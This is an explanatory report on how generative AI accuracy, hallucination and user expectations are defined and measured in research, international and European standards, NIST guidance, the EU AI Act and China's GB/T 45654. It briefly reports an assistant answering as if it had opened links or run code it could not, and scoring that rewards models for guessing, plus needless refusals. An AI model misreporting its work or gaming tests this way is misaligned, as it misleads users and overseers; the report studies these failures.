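# Measuring the Accuracy of Generative AI Output Against What Users Expect: Standards, Benchmarks and Field Evidence

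## What counts as accurate, and what counts as meeting expectations

Generative AI systems produce text, code or images in reply to a request. The ones that write text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge collections of writing to predict which word comes next. Their answers can go wrong in two ways. A factual error is a statement that is false about the world, whatever the user wanted. An expectation mismatch is an answer that, even if true, does not give users what they asked for, needed or had come to expect. Standards bodies, researchers and auditors have built tests for both, but they do not always mean the same thing by "accuracy" or "hallucination", so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which failure it measures.

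### Why a language model can write fluent falsehoods

Predicting the next word teaches a model what sentences look like, but some sentences look the same whether they are true or false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that models would make errors even if all their training text were correct. Models learn spelling and grammar well because the patterns recur constantly, but no pattern predicts a private person's birthday. If the training text never gives the date, the model can still produce a normal sentence about the birthday, and it fills in a plausible day.

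A model can sort a mix of statements, half valid and half wrong, by the probability it assigns to each. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's rate of wrong output is at least roughly twice its rate of mistakes in this sorting, provided its probabilities are reasonably well calibrated and there are far more possible wrong statements than valid ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss the capitals of countries, which appear often in the text. The result applies to a model after this first stage of training, and later stages remove many of the errors.

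They do not remove all of them, and Kalai and colleagues partly blame scoring. Most tests count correct answers and give nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam in which a blank guarantees a zero but a wild guess might be right.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop's assistant: "My headphones arrived on 3 March. What is the last day I can send them back for a refund?" The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, so the deadline is 2 April. Here are four possible replies.

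| | Satisfying | Unsatisfying |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "2 April, which is 30 days after delivery." | "The deadline depends on the delivery date. Please see our returns policy." |
| **False** | "You have until 30 April, so there is no rush." | "Most items have a 60-day window, though exceptions apply." |

The reference to the returns policy is factually correct but doesn't answer the customer's question. The reply promising 30 April does the most damage, because the customer gets a clear date, thanks the assistant and loses the refund. That reply counts as satisfying at the end of the chat but no longer does on 3 April, after the real deadline has passed. A milder example of a false but satisfying answer is "2 April, because the law gives you 30 days", which names the right day but gives the wrong reason, since the 30 days are the shop's own rule. The customer can safely act on this answer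 despite the factual error.

When researchers score accuracy and meeting expectations separately, they often find answers that are correct but unsatisfying. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models in conversations with simulated users, which are other language models playing people with particular needs. In 43.8% of the 4,594 coding conversations that ended with a working program and were scored on the user's needs, the assistant left at least one expressed need partly or wholly unmet. The share ranged from 22.3% for one professional persona to 66.7% for a user who wanted plain language. No real programmers took part, so little can be inferred about how often people leave dissatisfied, but the results show that a working program is poor evidence that the user got the help they asked for.

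*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports the opposite case among real users. A fact-check of 50 conversations found two users who had picked the option with the most mistakes.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Now suppose the shop gives its assistant a copy of the returns policy that wrongly allows 60 days, and the assistant replies "2 May". That answer is faithful, which some writers call grounded, because it agrees with the source the model was given. It is not factual, because it disagrees with the shop's real rule. If the assistant had ignored the copy and replied "2 April", its answer would have been factual but not faithful.

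A test that only compares answers with the supplied page would mark "2 May" as correct, even though the customer would miss the deadline. The two cases also need different fixes, since the shop has to correct the page in one and the model's behaviour in the other.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, adopted this distinction but noted that some researchers treat the source document itself as "the fact", which makes faithfulness and factuality the same thing. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Guidance for Output Data Quality of Generative AI Application*, a draft proposal for an international standard, lists the two separately. Which matters more depends on the task. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants the contract's own figures, even if they are wrong. Ji and colleagues found very little tolerance for unfaithful text in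 summarization and more in open-ended conversation, where keeping the user engaged also matters.

### What researchers call a hallucination

In the broadest sense, a hallucination is generated content that seems to be supported by the given source or by known facts but isn't. Researchers disagree about which kind of support should count.

Ji and colleagues define hallucinations by comparing the output with its source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. For example, a summary says US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021, when the article says 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, a summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions. The addition might be true, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that such additions can provide useful background.

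Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, sort by what the text conflicts with:

- Input-conflicting: a summary renames the user's friend Hill as Lucas.
- Context-conflicting: an answer about the basketball commissioner Silver starts calling him Stern halfway through.
- Fact-conflicting: the model names the wrong mother for a medieval king of Portugal.

Their "input" includes the instruction as well as any document, so a reply that misunderstands the request can count as a hallucination. The term therefore covers some failures to meet users' expectations. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) uses only two classes of hallucination, factuality and faithfulness.

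*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that both of these schemes confuse hallucination with factual error. It keeps Ji's pair of terms but redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data. Suppose a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris Games, which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. If it answers Tokyo, the answer is false but consistent with its training data, so *HalluLens* classes it as a factual error and not a hallucination. A model does hallucinate when it praises the novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. It also hallucinates if it is asked where a document places the 2024 Games and answers Paris when the document says Mars.

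Their main argument for separate tests is that the two problems have different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when unsure makes it invent less but does not add to what it knows, whereas access to outside documents supplies missing facts. A developer cannot tell from a single combined score which remedy a model needs. They add that judging factuality requires an outside authority, which can be controversial, while the training data provides a reference internal to the model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits a similar argument to Augenstein and colleagues (2024) and builds its own tests on it.

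The argument about remedies is convincing, but the internal reference is hard to use because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume leading models were trained on, and by asking about things that do not exist. Their rule is also lenient, because it does not count content as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, and a large sample of the web supports many false claims.

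The schemes therefore classify the same sentence differently. Zhang and colleagues would record a fact-conflicting hallucination for the Tokyo answer, while Bang and colleagues would record none. Zhang and colleagues also count every claim that nobody can check as a hallucination, to keep the standard clear, though they admit that others disagree. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, would mark such a claim "unknown" and leave it out of the count.

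Liu and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call that a hallucination, but one who works on general questions would not. They propose that every test should state its reference world (what counts as true), what part of that world the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those rules. The tester must still choose whether the shop's faulty page or its real policy is the reference for the headphones, and must state that choice.

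### Where expectations come from

Expectations have no single reference either. They come from at least four places, and these can pull against each other.

The words of a request are the easiest part to test, but they state only part of what a person wants. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, started from 4.8 million real conversations and kept 12,000 in which users wrote many corrections and follow-up questions after the first answer. These replies revealed an average of 2.91 separate expectations per conversation. Because of how the conversations were selected, the average does not describe ordinary use, where many people read one answer and leave.

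A product's purpose fills in some of what the request leaves out. Someone who asks a shop's assistant about refunds is asking about that shop's rules, but the same question to a general chatbot may call for an account of consumer law. Purpose also affects how much harm a mistake does. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for an elevator. In one of the customer-service cases that Deng and colleagues describe, 17 of the 20 models correctly restored a customer's service but still failed at the product's job, because they then passed the customer to a manager when company policy said to close the case.

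Users' expectations also depend on what the provider promises in advertising, in the interface and in what the assistant says about itself. If a banner above the chat reads "Answers based on your order", the customer can fairly assume the assistant has looked up the delivery date. The fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* includes two cases where a model said it could help with a language-learning task and then failed to do it.

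Finally, users bring their own beliefs about what the system can do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free assistant that could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier sessions. They screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming. In 450 of them, about 4%, a user wrote as though the assistant had an ability it lacked, for example by pasting a link and asking it to use the data there. The assistant refused outright in only a minority of these cases. Sometimes it answered with a caveat, and sometimes it answered as if it had done the work. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that some users may only have been checking whether the request would work. Many newer assistants can open links, so whether such a belief is correct depends on the product.

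Some expectations should not be met. One user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* asked whether COVID-19 vaccines were safe and thought the factually correct replies were propaganda, so a satisfaction score would count those replies as failures.

### Cases that are hard to classify

**Omission.** If the shop refuses to take back opened headphones, the answer "2 April" is still true, but a customer who isn't told this may lose the refund. Zhang and colleagues classify this as incompleteness, separate from hallucination. Their example is a reply that promises four steps for changing a flat tire and gives two. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which deals with answers to scholarly questions, also codes omission separately from incorrectness and applies both codes where both occur. Some of the omissions it records left answers that looked plausible but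 were unusable in practice.

Omissions are also hard to catch automatically. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), eight versions of a model grader, a language model that scores another model's output, had to tell damaged AI-written clinical notes from the intact versions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 when a statement had been added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when one was missing.

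**Outdated facts.** If the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 last week, an assistant that still says 30 is making a factual error. Whether the error also counts as a hallucination depends on the classification scheme. A tester whose answer key dates from last month will mark the answer correct. Liu and colleagues recommend using a versioned reference, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia.

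**False premises.** A customer may ask, "On what day does my 60-day refund period end?" when no such period exists. The reply "2 May" accepts the false premise, even though the date is calculated correctly. A good reply has to correct the customer's mistake. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user says that Freedonia is on the US east coast and asks for its capital. The model answers "Freedstadt", even though it has a document saying that the country comes from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. They count this as a hallucination because they rank the document above the user's words. In a game of make-believe, a tester might reasonably rank the user's words above the document.

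**Abstention.** The reply "I can't see your order, so I can't give you a date" makes no false claim about the deadline, but it doesn't give the customer a date. Most people would call it a good answer if the assistant really has no way to find out. If the delivery date is in the customer's own message, as it was here, Zhang and colleagues would call the reply under-informative. Kalai and colleagues cite an OpenAI ranking that puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but the ranking doesn't specify how far apart the three should be.

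Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and some value *t* in between for an abstention. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, it should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Most leaderboards in effect set *t* at zero. Under that rule, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, even though o4-mini got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

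## What international, European and American standards say about accuracy

Standards bodies defined quality in terms of people's needs long before generative AI chatbots existed. Their standards are voluntary but gain legal force when a contract or law refers to them. The general standards apply to any product, including generative AI, but they do not explain how to test generated text. The newer standards that should explain this are mostly drafts. The European Union has passed a law that requires some AI systems to be accurate but does not specify how accurate they must be.

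### Quality as meeting a need

The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the quality management vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines quality as the degree to which a thing's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. It defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". The customer with the headphones states a need for a date and implies that the date should follow the shop's rules. Consumer law may add obligatory requirements. A reply that only points to the returns policy gives no date, so it is a poor answer under ISO 9000 even though it is true. The definition covers both factual errors and expectation mismatches. But someone has to write the requirements down before anyone can test against them, and implied requirements are easy to leave out.

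ISO 9241-11, a usability standard from 2018, defines effectiveness as the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Suppose a customer wants a refund and has to claim it by 2 April. The reply "You have until 30 April" is ineffective even if the customer is pleased with it, because the standard treats satisfaction as a separate part of usability. The reply "2 April, because the law gives you 30 days" is effective even though the reason is false. To test effectiveness, researchers have to watch people act on the answers as well as grade them.

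Software engineers have a narrower term, functional correctness. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) use it in ISO/IEC 25010, their general model of software quality, and extend that model to AI in ISO/IEC 25059. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is adopting the second edition of the AI model in parallel. CEN's draft, *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), defines functional correctness as the degree to which a system "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision". According to the draft, AI systems, especially those that use machine learning, do not usually achieve this in every circumstance. The model therefore allows occasional wrong answers, and the buyer has to decide how many are too many. The draft defines robustness as maintaining the level of functional correctness in any circumstances, for instance when the customer misspells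 "headphones" or writes in Polish.

The quality model lists functional correctness separately from functional appropriateness, which is whether a product's functions help people accomplish their tasks. The distinction matters in contracts. If a shop requires only functional correctness, it has no grounds for complaint when the supplier's AI assistant answers every question by referring customers to the returns page, as long as what it says is true.

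Judging whether results are "correct" also requires someone to have specified the correct result. That is easy for a return date and hard for a request such as "write a friendly reply to this complaint", which has thousands of acceptable answers. The drafters acknowledge in their introduction that conventional software testing cannot always measure whether an AI system achieves the planned result, and they leave testing to other standards. National bodies voted on the draft between December 2025 and March 2026, and CEN plans to publish it in July 2027. The first edition, from 2023, remains current until then.

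### Drafts for language and generative systems

In July 2026 the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC had 44 published standards and 48 under development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government portal on quality. The documents that deal most directly with generated text were all still under development.

ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluation methods for systems that process natural language, is the furthest along. It is a Draft International Standard (DIS), the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. Finland's standards association, SFS, invited comments from 6 September to 4 November 2026 in its notice *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026). According to the notice, the purpose is to measure the quality of a system's results "to assess its functional suitability", a category that includes functional correctness in ISO/IEC 25059. Testers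 can therefore use the draft as a source of methods for applying the ISO/IEC 25059 quality model.

The toolbox is large. The German standards body's edition, DIN's *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026), runs to more than 110 pages and covers tasks from language identification to lip reading. For tasks in which a system sorts items into fixed categories, the contents list gives four familiar metrics:

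- Accuracy is the share of all items that the system labels correctly.
- Precision is the share of the items it flags that really belong to the category.
- Recall is the share of the items in the category that it finds.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number.

Accuracy is not among the common metrics for generated text. These include BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and COMET, which compare the output with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. BLEU counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, in its basic form, counts how many of the reference's sequences occur in the output. Neither gives extra weight to the words that carry the facts, such as the date in "You can return the headphones until 2 April".

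| Reply | True? | Reference words found in the reply | Reference word pairs found in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can return the headphones until 30 April." | No | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| "The last day to send them back is 2 April." | Yes | 3 of 8 | 1 of 7 |

The false reply scores more than twice as high as the true one because it changes only one word, even though that word is the answer. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so it would give the second reply some credit for writing "send back" instead of "return". It is still a poor check on dates, since a language model tends to represent "2" and "30" similarly too. Perplexity, also on the list, measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and a fluent false statement can be very predictable.

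The draft also covers human ratings. One method, the mean opinion score, averages raters' scores, and its value for checking facts depends on whether the raters know the shop's rules. Several others test whether listeners can understand synthetic speech. No heading in the contents list mentions factuality, faithfulness or hallucination. The sections on quality criteria, error criteria and question answering are the most likely to contain a factual check. If they don't, a developer could apply the listed metrics for generated text correctly and still not know how many of the system's statements are false.

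A second project, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, deals with systems that take a text prompt and return text. The proposal, which the British standards body BSI published as *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, lists hallucination among the new risks of generative AI. It covers benchmarking, which scores a system against criteria fixed in advance, and red teaming, in which people or other models write prompts to expose a system's weaknesses. A red team may discover that the shop's assistant invents a longer refund period when a customer gets angry, but only a benchmark with a representative set of questions can estimate how often ordinary customers get a wrong date.

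The proposers complain that current assessments are fragmented, and they want results that different organisations can reproduce and compare. Yet they decline to set technical quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. A tool that drafts birthday messages does need less testing than one that answers medical questions, but leaving the quantities open makes results harder to compare. If an assistant answers 50 randomly chosen questions without an error, its true error rate could still be close to 6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 3,000 questions without an error, that limit is about 0.1%. Two suppliers could therefore follow the same specification and report "no errors found" on evidence of very different strength. The project was still at an early stage in mid-2026, when ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* listed it as an approved work item with a working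 group's draft.

ISO/IEC 25590 covers the quality of the output itself. It began as a proposal whose outline, published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, has separate entries for faithfulness and factuality. Under factuality, testers should check statements against credible, up-to-date sources, which is close to what researchers mean by the word. The faithfulness entry differs from researchers' usage because it combines consistency, understanding of context and obedience to constraints, and suggests judging them partly by tone and style. What researchers call faithfulness appears under "consistency", which requires that a summary contain only statements that follow from its source. Another entry, "contextual hallucination", describes language models' limited understanding of context but gives no way to recognise such a hallucination in an answer.

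These are notes for a standard that a committee has yet to write, so the definitions may well improve. Under the current definitions, a supplier could report high "faithfulness" for a summary that has the right tone but incorrect figures. The outline also proposes using a GPT model to grade consistency, relevance and fluency. This would tie the measurements to one family of products, and scores may shift whenever the provider updates the model.

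The project is also late. The form that the Bureau of Indian Standards published set a target publication date of 15 December 2026. But the committee registered the project only on 3 February 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) listing, *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications*, and the Luxembourg data sheet still had it under development in July. The committee cannot meet the target because the text must pass committee review and a national vote.

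### Two official vocabularies

A definition of hallucination in ISO/IEC 22989, the basic AI vocabulary, could end some of the confusion over terms, but the draft generative AI amendment does not add one. National bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Konzepte und Terminologie der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025), between August and November 2025. It adds definitions of a prompt, a large language model and a retrieval-augmented generation system, which looks up existing data before it writes, and notes that such retrieval helps mitigate hallucinations.

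The draft says a generative system can draw existing information from the user's input, from the data used to build the model, or from an external repository such as a database. A tester who traces an error, such as a wrong deadline, to one of these sources knows where to look for the fault. The draft also describes AI alignment as the effort to make a system's use and outcomes fit people's values and expectations. This description adds expectations to the official vocabulary but doesn't provide a way to measure them.

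In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the term "confabulation". NIST AI 600-1, its voluntary 2024 guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, defines this as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. NIST also includes outputs that depart from the prompt or contradict the system's earlier statements in the same conversation, so the term is about as broad as "hallucination" in Zhang and colleagues' scheme.

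NIST's definition of confabulation takes into account how confidently a system states a falsehood, which most factual tests don't measure. "You have until 30 April, so there is no rush" is a clear confabulation. "It may be 30 April, but please check your receipt" is just as wrong about the date, but it is much less likely to make the customer miss the refund. A tester applying the definition must therefore record how confident the output sounds as well as whether it is true. AI 600-1 sets no acceptable rate of confabulation, and NIST covers how to run and analyze tests in two later documents, AI 800-2 and AI 800-3.

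### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 legally requires accuracy only of high-risk systems. These include AI used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. A system that ranks job applicants and summarises their CVs would probably count as high-risk, while a shop's returns assistant normally would not.

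Article 15 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems and put them on the market, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout the system's life. They must also declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page explains. Article 13 describes the figure as the level of accuracy against which the provider has tested the system and "which can be expected", and requires the instructions to list any foreseeable circumstances that could change that level. So a provider that tested a CV summariser only on tidy English documents could not honestly present the result as what an employer should expect from scanned CVs in five languages. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so an applicant whose summary leaves out a degree may never see the accuracy figure.

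"Accuracy" has an unusual meaning in this law. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Commission's request for supporting standards, which explains accuracy as the system's capability to "perform the task for which it has been designed". The request distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, the share of correct predictions. On the Commission's reading, a CV summary with no false sentences can still fail the accuracy requirement if it omits what a recruiter needs to judge the applicant. The legal term therefore covers some unmet user expectations as well as factual errors. It does not cover every expectation, because the system is judged against the purpose for which the provider designed it.

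A provider must support its judgement with documents. Annex IV of the Act requires it to name the metrics, explain why they suit the system, and report the expected accuracy overall and for the relevant groups of people. Most providers may assess their own compliance, but national authorities can check it later. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put the maximum fine at 15 million euros.

None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*). It postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The obligations for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, machinery and toys, begin on 2 August 2028 (National Law Review).

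### The missing European accuracy standard

EU product laws usually state the result a manufacturer must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the law. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but they must then persuade the authorities that their method is good enough.

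CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, the second part of a standard called the AI trustworthiness framework ("prEN" marks a European draft). DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* listings give a start date of 15 May 2025 for that version. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the standards for the AI Act (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who consulted the work programme in January 2026, still expected Part 2 to explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics.

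By July 2026, the subject of Part 2 had changed from accuracy and robustness to transparency. The Luxembourg data sheet listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and none on accuracy. On 4 August, the committee restarted its work on accuracy as a separate Part 4, and DIN gives the same start date for a Part 5 on robustness. DIN lists the draft of Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary mentions only transparency, so anyone who looks there for the European accuracy requirements will find the wrong document.

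Part 4 will contain terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry. Because it has to cover systems as different as a CV summariser and a tumour detector, it is unlikely to specify a metric for either, let alone a minimum score.

Time is also short, with sixteen months between the start of Part 4 and the date the first accuracy obligations apply. In that time the committee must draft the standard, consult the national bodies and publish it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the standard's substance before deciding whether to cite it. The revision of ISO/IEC 25059 will take 19 months from the opening of its national vote to its planned publication, even though a full draft existed at the start. The committee may move faster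 under the October 2025 measures, but providers would be unwise to count on a cited accuracy standard by December 2027.

### Four choices a standard is unlikely to settle

Even a standard published on time would leave much undecided. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate enough, and argue that each involves a judgement about which harms to accept. Their example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a skin cancer.

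One skin cancer app advertised an accuracy of 99.8%. If 2 in every 1,000 moles are melanomas, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also right 99.8% of the time, but it finds no cancer. Missed cancers and false alarms count equally in an accuracy score. A developer can give missed cancers more weight, but has to decide how many unnecessary examinations are as bad as one missed melanoma, and some ethicists doubt that anyone can compare the two on a single scale.

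**How to balance several metrics.** Developers often merge precision and recall into an F-score. With precision *P* and recall *R*, the formula is

F = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*),

where a larger β gives more weight to recall. Setting β to 1 gives the common F1. Take one program with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another with the figures reversed. Both have an F1 of 0.72, although the first misses 40% of melanomas and the second misses 10%. With β set to 2, their scores become 0.64 and 0.82. The photographs and the programs are the same in both calculations, so the ranking depends entirely on how much the developer thinks a missed cancer matters. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately, so that an outsider can see the trade-off.

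Test photographs for melanoma software should reflect the patients who will use it, because melanoma looks different in different populations. A test set balanced by sex and by ethnicity can still include very few Black women. Developers should probably keep photographs of the same patient together so that the test measures performance on new patients, but this makes the set harder to balance in other respects. Statistical methods can show how much a score would vary between similar samples, but they can't reveal errors in a group that the data barely contains.

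It seems natural to set the accuracy threshold for skin-checking software by comparison with a human expert, but the average dermatologist and the best one would give different thresholds. The threshold also depends on the software's role. If the software replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, it should be more accurate than the dermatologist. Lower accuracy may be enough if it only adds a check for people who would otherwise wait until their family doctor noticed something.

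The same choices arise for generated text, usually with less to check the output against. The provider of the CV summariser must decide whether an invented qualification is worse than an omitted one, and whether to report the two separately. It needs test CVs from people with career breaks and foreign degrees. It also needs a threshold, although recruiters disagree about what a good summary contains and there is no equivalent of the laboratory result that confirms or rules out a melanoma.

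Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard to be procedural, telling providers how to make and document these choices but not what to choose. European standards bodies tend to avoid contested questions of value, and researchers have not agreed on acceptable error rates across so many uses. A single pass mark would be too strict for some systems and dangerously lax for others. A procedural standard can still be useful, because if a provider has to record and explain its decision to accept a recall of 0.6, a regulator or a hospital can challenge it. They cannot do that when the only published figure is an F1 of 0.72.

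However, a provider can carefully justify a bad threshold. Providers mostly assess themselves, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that compliance could become a superficial comparison of models, with little attention to the harm a system might do in use. Their doubts about standards for particular tasks seem too strong for cases such as melanoma detection, where regulators could at least require a minimum recall on an agreed set of patients. For open-ended text, where experts disagree about the right answer, a European standard may be able to offer no more than a procedure. China's national standard for generative AI instead sets numerical pass marks.

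## China's national standard and its pass marks

GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and requires at least 90% of their sampled output to pass a safety test. The test covers 31 risks, from political subversion to age discrimination. Only two of them directly concern the accuracy and helpfulness of answers, so a high pass rate is weak evidence of either.

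"GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding. The standard supports the binding Interim Measures of July 2023, which require providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explains that companies whose services could influence public opinion must register them with the authorities and document how they comply. Bit Wise was writing about the May 2024 draft, which gave detailed guidelines for those documents, and thought the standard might become binding in practice.

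### Accuracy, reliability and help for the user

Clause 5.2 covers model output. To improve accuracy, providers must use technical measures that make answers respond better to the user's intent, agree more closely with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and contain fewer errors. To improve reliability, they must give answers a sensible format and more valid content to make them more helpful to users.

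Like the EU's AI Act, China's standard counts some mismatches with user expectations as failures of accuracy. If a patient asks a medical chatbot how long to wait between two doses of a painkiller and it correctly explains how the drug works instead, the answer falls short on accuracy because it misses the patient's intent. It also falls short on reliability because it doesn't help.

Appendix A separates the two failures more clearly. Its last category, A.5, applies to services with high safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling, financial information and critical infrastructure. It lists two risks:

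- Inaccurate content, which is "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception".
- Unreliable content, which has no gross errors but "cannot help the user".

If the chatbot tells the patient to take the next dose after 20 minutes, its answer is inaccurate. If it lectures on how painkillers work instead of answering, its response is unreliable. Treating the lecture as a safety risk makes sense because a patient who gets no answer may guess. But the word "grossly" excludes smaller errors, so an answer of five hours might pass even if the leaflet specifies six hours.

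### How the test works

The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least once a month. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and read the model's answers. They also check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions automatically, for example with keyword lists. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of answers must pass in each check. The test uses the model's raw output, so users may see different answers if the provider filters them.

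The bank has a minimum number of questions for each risk:

| Category | Risks | Minimum per risk | Minimum in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in higher-risk services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Provider's choice | | | 870 |
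| **Whole bank** | **31** | | **2,000** |

These minimums do not reflect how often people ask about each subject. A buyer therefore can't use the pass rate to work out what share of answers will be acceptable in ordinary use.

A separate test for refusals uses two more question banks, one the model should refuse and one it should answer. Each bank has at least 500 questions, and assessors draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer cover China's political system and history as well as gender, age and health, so a provider cannot pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

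The 5% limit protects users from needless refusals, a common way that models fall short of what users expect. However, assessors count only whether the model answered, so a wrong answer satisfies the limit as well as a right one. The standard also has no rule for "I don't know". If assessors count that as a refusal, a model that guesses will score better than one that says it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues criticise other tests for rewarding guessing in this way.

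Most of these figures come from an earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. That document had the same wording on accuracy and reliability, but it required the sample sizes and refusal limits. In the 2025 standard, only the 90% pass rate is in the main text. The bank size, sample sizes and refusal limits are in an appendix marked "for reference", which gives providers more room to argue for a different method.

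### How an inaccurate service can pass

The test does not measure accuracy or reliability separately. Assessors check that the provider's internal rules set requirements for both and that its technical documents describe measures to improve them. A provider could meet this condition by showing that its medical chatbot consults a drug database, without showing how often the chatbot's answers match it.

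The standard is stricter about the examples that people write or label to teach a model its tasks. Staff must spot-check every batch and relabel it if they find inaccurate content. Providers must also publish the service's limitations and suitable uses. This could give users more realistic expectations, but a provider can meet the requirement without publishing an error rate.

The two A.5 risks do bring some inaccurate and unhelpful answers into the pass rate, but they carry little weight. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 40 on these risks, or 2%, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20. If the service fails all 20 and passes everything else, its pass rate is

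(1,000 − 20) / 1,000 = 98%.

Even if all 40 questions happened to be in the sample, the service would score 96%.

This calculation assumes that no other answer fails. In practice some probably would, because assessors check each answer for all 31 risks. A medical chatbot that makes a gross error in reply to a question about age discrimination should fail that question too. Some dangerous falsehoods also fall under other risks, such as "false and harmful information" or harm to someone's health. The standard requires at least 70 questions on those two risks combined. A service that failed these 70 as well as the 40 on accuracy and helpfulness would still score about 94.5%.

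The test is even weaker for a shop's assistant, because A.5 covers only higher-risk services. The false reply "You have until 30 April" would probably pass, because retail is not among the examples of higher-risk services and one shop's returns policy is unlikely to count as scientific knowledge or mainstream perception.

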